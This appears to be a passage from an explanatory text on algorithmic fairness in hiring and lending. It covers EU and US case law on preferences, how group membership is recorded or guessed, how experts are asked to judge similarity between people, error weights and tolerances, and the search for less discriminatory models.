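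Separate cutoffs treat equal scores differently depending on group. An institution has to choose between this inconsistency across groups, which is easy to see, and inconsistency within groups, which is much harder to notice. Lipton and colleagues argue that policymakers could at least reason about a pair of cutoffs, while the settings of a training method mean little to them. American law nevertheless bans employers from using separate cutoffs on tests, while it may tolerate a model that uses hair length to achieve similar rates across groups.

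### Near-equal candidates in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union has allowed limited preferences for women in public employment, provided that each candidate is assessed individually. The court set the limits in three judgments.

The city of Bremen required that a woman get a post ahead of an equally qualified man wherever women held fewer than half of the posts at that level. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected this rule because the priority was absolute and unconditional. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a very similar rule for teachers in North Rhine-Westphalia because a clause let the man have the post if reasons specific to him tilted the balance in his favour. The Court required an objective assessment of everything specific to each candidate, and the woman's priority had to give way when that assessment favoured the man.

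*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a Swedish rule that gave professorships to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex, even over a better-qualified candidate of the other sex, unless the difference was so great that the appointment would not be objective. The Court found this rule disproportionate. But it accepted a preference between candidates with equal or nearly equal merits, again subject to an objective assessment of every candidate's personal situation.

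This resembles (ε, δ) individual fairness in that candidates must be within some small distance ε of each other before group membership may count, though the judges never put a number on ε. The important difference is that δ is as large as it can be, since one near-equal candidate gets the post and the other gets nothing. For the ten applicants, a European employer might be able to prefer B's 70 to A's 70, subject to that assessment, but could not prefer B's 70 to A's 90.

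The required assessment is an obstacle for automated decisions. A model that adds a fixed bonus to every woman's score, with no way to set it aside, looks more like the Bremen rule than the German teachers' rule. An employer could instead use a model to find nearly equal candidates and let a person choose among them, since a person can consider information missing from the data.

The United States once took a similar approach. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court let a California county promote a woman who scored 73 in an interview over a man who scored 75, under a voluntary plan that treated sex as one factor among several. Husch Blackwell notes that the decision still stands, although the Justice Department's 2026 opinion quotes the dissent with approval.

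### When nobody has recorded the group

An institution can't measure a gap between groups unless it knows which group each person belongs to. American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race or sex, but for home loans federal law requires them to collect both. That is why studies of racial gaps in lending often use mortgage data.

Since 1966, employers with enough staff have had to report their workers' race and sex to the government, and the EEOC has used the reports to look for signs of discrimination. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the requirement, and in December it voted 2–1 to do so (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Employers can still keep such records, but outsiders will find it harder to detect gaps between groups.

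European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. Their providers may process special-category data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The exception does not make it lawful to prefer someone because of their ethnicity.

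Institutions without records of people's group membership often guess it. A common American method estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Errors in these guesses can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

Suppose a lender accepts 70% of applicants from a richer area and 30% from a poorer one, whatever their group, and that groups A and B are the same size. Four fifths of A live in the richer area and four fifths of B in the poorer one. The true acceptance rates are 62% for A and 38% for B, a gap of 24 points. An auditor who guesses group from area alone will report a gap of 40 points, because area also determines the acceptance rate. If the auditor's guesses were wrong for a random fifth of each group, the reported gap would be only about 14 points.

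Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, analysed these errors and tested them on mortgage applications. Assigning each person to their most likely group usually exaggerated the gap between groups, and the size of the exaggeration depended heavily on how sure the auditor had to be before assigning anyone. Splitting each person between groups by probability, such as 70% in one and 30% in another, tended to understate the gap.

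Correcting a model using guessed groups can also leave a real gap. Suppose the lender closes the apparent gap by accepting 40 more of every 100 applicants in the poorer area. For every 100 applicants from each group, 14 members of A in that area had been refused. If the lender accepts all 14 of them and 26 members of B, both guessed groups have an acceptance rate of 70%, but the true rates are 76% for A and 64% for B.

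Some methods don't need group labels. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) trains a model to limit the average error for any set of people above a minimum size, which protects even a minority that nobody has identified. But limiting a group's error is a different aim from equalizing acceptance rates, and the people with the highest error may turn out to be those with faulty records.

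Individual fairness needs group labels less often than group fairness does. An auditor can compute the consistency score without knowing anyone's group. But if the similarity metric corrects for group disadvantage, the institution has to know who belongs to the disadvantaged group.

### Asking people who is similar

Individual fairness also depends on missing information, because no dataset records how similar two people are. One solution is to ask people who know the field.

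*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) shows how to estimate how similar applicants are by asking an expert few questions. With 1,000 applicants there are 499,500 pairs, too many to judge one by one. The method picks one applicant, r, as a reference point and asks the expert which of two others is more similar to r. About 10,000 such comparisons are enough to sort everyone by their distance from r. The expert then gives some of these distances as numbers from 0 to 1. About 90 such answers are enough to locate the points in the sorted list where the distance passes 0.1, 0.2 and so on, which gives each applicant's distance from r to within 0.1.

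Distances from r say something about every other pair as well. If d is a true metric, going from r to y by way of x can't be shorter than going directly, so

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If x is 0.2 from r and y is 0.5 from r, then x and y are at least 0.3 apart. A decision rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition when their distance is taken to be 0.3 therefore also satisfies it for their real distance. Using the estimate may make the individual fairness requirement stricter than necessary, but never looser.

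It can be far too strict, however. If one applicant is much stronger than r and another is much weaker, both may be 0.5 from r. The estimated distance between them is then zero, so the rule has to give them the same chance. Adding reference people helps, since the institution can use the largest estimate for each pair, but each added person requires up to 10,000 further comparisons, or about 83 hours of an expert's time at 30 seconds per comparison. Ilvento also shows how to extend the estimates from a sample to new applicants, if the distances follow a pattern that a model can learn.

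The method assumes an expert who is consistent, knows the field and has no explicit biases. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) requires less of its judges, who see two people and say whether both should get the same treatment. Their answers don't have to fit any metric. Training then minimises errors while limiting how differently the model treats two people who the judges said should be treated the same. With enough pairs, the guarantee carries over to new people. In a preliminary study with profiles from the COMPAS data, judges differed widely in what they considered fair, and the loss of accuracy from enforcing their judgements also varied widely.

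Disagreement among judges can cause problems even when every judge is sensible. Suppose that three judges compare Ana, Bea and Cleo. The first thinks all three deserve the same treatment, the second thinks so only of Ana and Bea, and the third only of Bea and Cleo. By majority vote, Ana must get the same treatment as Bea, and Bea the same as Cleo. Ana and Cleo must then get the same treatment too, although only the first judge thinks they should. If the institution instead requires the same treatment only for pairs on which all three judges call for it, it has nothing to enforce here. The metric therefore depends as much on the panel's composition and voting rule as on its members' expertise.

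### Who sets the weights and tolerances?

Even with complete data and an agreed metric, someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable and how much each kind of mistake counts. For criminal justice, Wu and colleagues propose to minimise a weighted sum of errors,

α × false negatives + β × false positives

while keeping the groups' error rates within a small tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. They want institutions to justify the ratio of α to β in public, since it expresses how much worse one mistake is than the other. In a cancer screening test, a missed case may be more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. In lending, they consider it worse to refuse someone who would repay than to lend to someone who won't, a view that few banks would share. The weights are also easy to get wrong. The paper's ratio for the lending case puts more weight on false positives, but its formula for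 the same case counts only false negatives.

Whether a tolerance is set as a difference or a ratio matters as well as its size. Acceptance rates of 10% and 5% are within 5 points of each other, but they fail the four-fifths rule because the second is half of the first. Rates of 90% and 80% pass the four-fifths rule but exceed the 5-point tolerance. A selective employer would therefore prefer the tolerance in points, and one that accepts nearly everyone would prefer the ratio.

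US agencies used to help decide which fairness requirements apply, through the four-fifths rule and the hiring guidelines. As the agencies withdraw, that decision is left to companies, state legislatures and judges, though judges can rule only on cases that someone can afford to bring.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

The third step of a disparate-impact case seems to offer a way to avoid choosing weights. If another model serves the employer equally well and has a smaller gap between groups, the employer has little reason to refuse it. Such a model is worth searching for, because equally accurate models often differ in their effects on groups. In Lipton and colleagues' tests on employee attrition, for example, an employer who had trained only the ordinary model would not have known that another model had a slightly smaller gap and almost the same accuracy.

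In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) found mathematical and computational limits on such a search, but considered them weak enough that companies can usually look for better models. It is harder to show that an alternative will still be better when it is applied to new people. They concluded that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm won't work, and that courts need a standard of reasonableness.

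A company that tests many models and picks the one with the smallest measured gap in acceptance rates between groups needs fresh data to check it, because chance can make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the company tests 100 models on 500 people from each group, and every model has the same true gap and accepts about half of the applicants. Chance typically moves a measured gap by about 3 points in either direction. If these errors were independent across models, the smallest measured gap would be about 8 points below the true one. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

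The search also depends on what "equally effective" means. In the earlier example of an employer with 100 places, hiring by certificate produced 70 good workers but favoured group A, while hiring by practical test produced 60 good workers with equal acceptance rates. Under the Justice Department's reading, the practical test is not an alternative because it produces fewer good workers. If the employer needed at least 60 good workers, both rules would meet that need, and the practical test would be less discriminatory.

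The decision in *Ricci* depended partly on a question of this kind. New Haven's exams gave the written part 60% of the marks and the oral part 40%, as a contract with the firefighters' union required. A witness had suggested weights of 30% and 70%, which would have made some Black candidates eligible for promotion. The Court found no evidence that these weights would have identified good officers equally well, but the city also had little evidence for the original weights, which were the result of bargaining.

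A search based only on accuracy and the gap between groups can also lead to a model that is unfair to individuals. Two models may have the same accuracy and the same gap, one because it weighs experience more sensibly and the other because it gives higher scores for long hair. The third step gives the court no reason to prefer the first. An employer who cares about both kinds of fairness would also have to compare how the alternatives treat similar people, using a metric that someone has defended beforehand.
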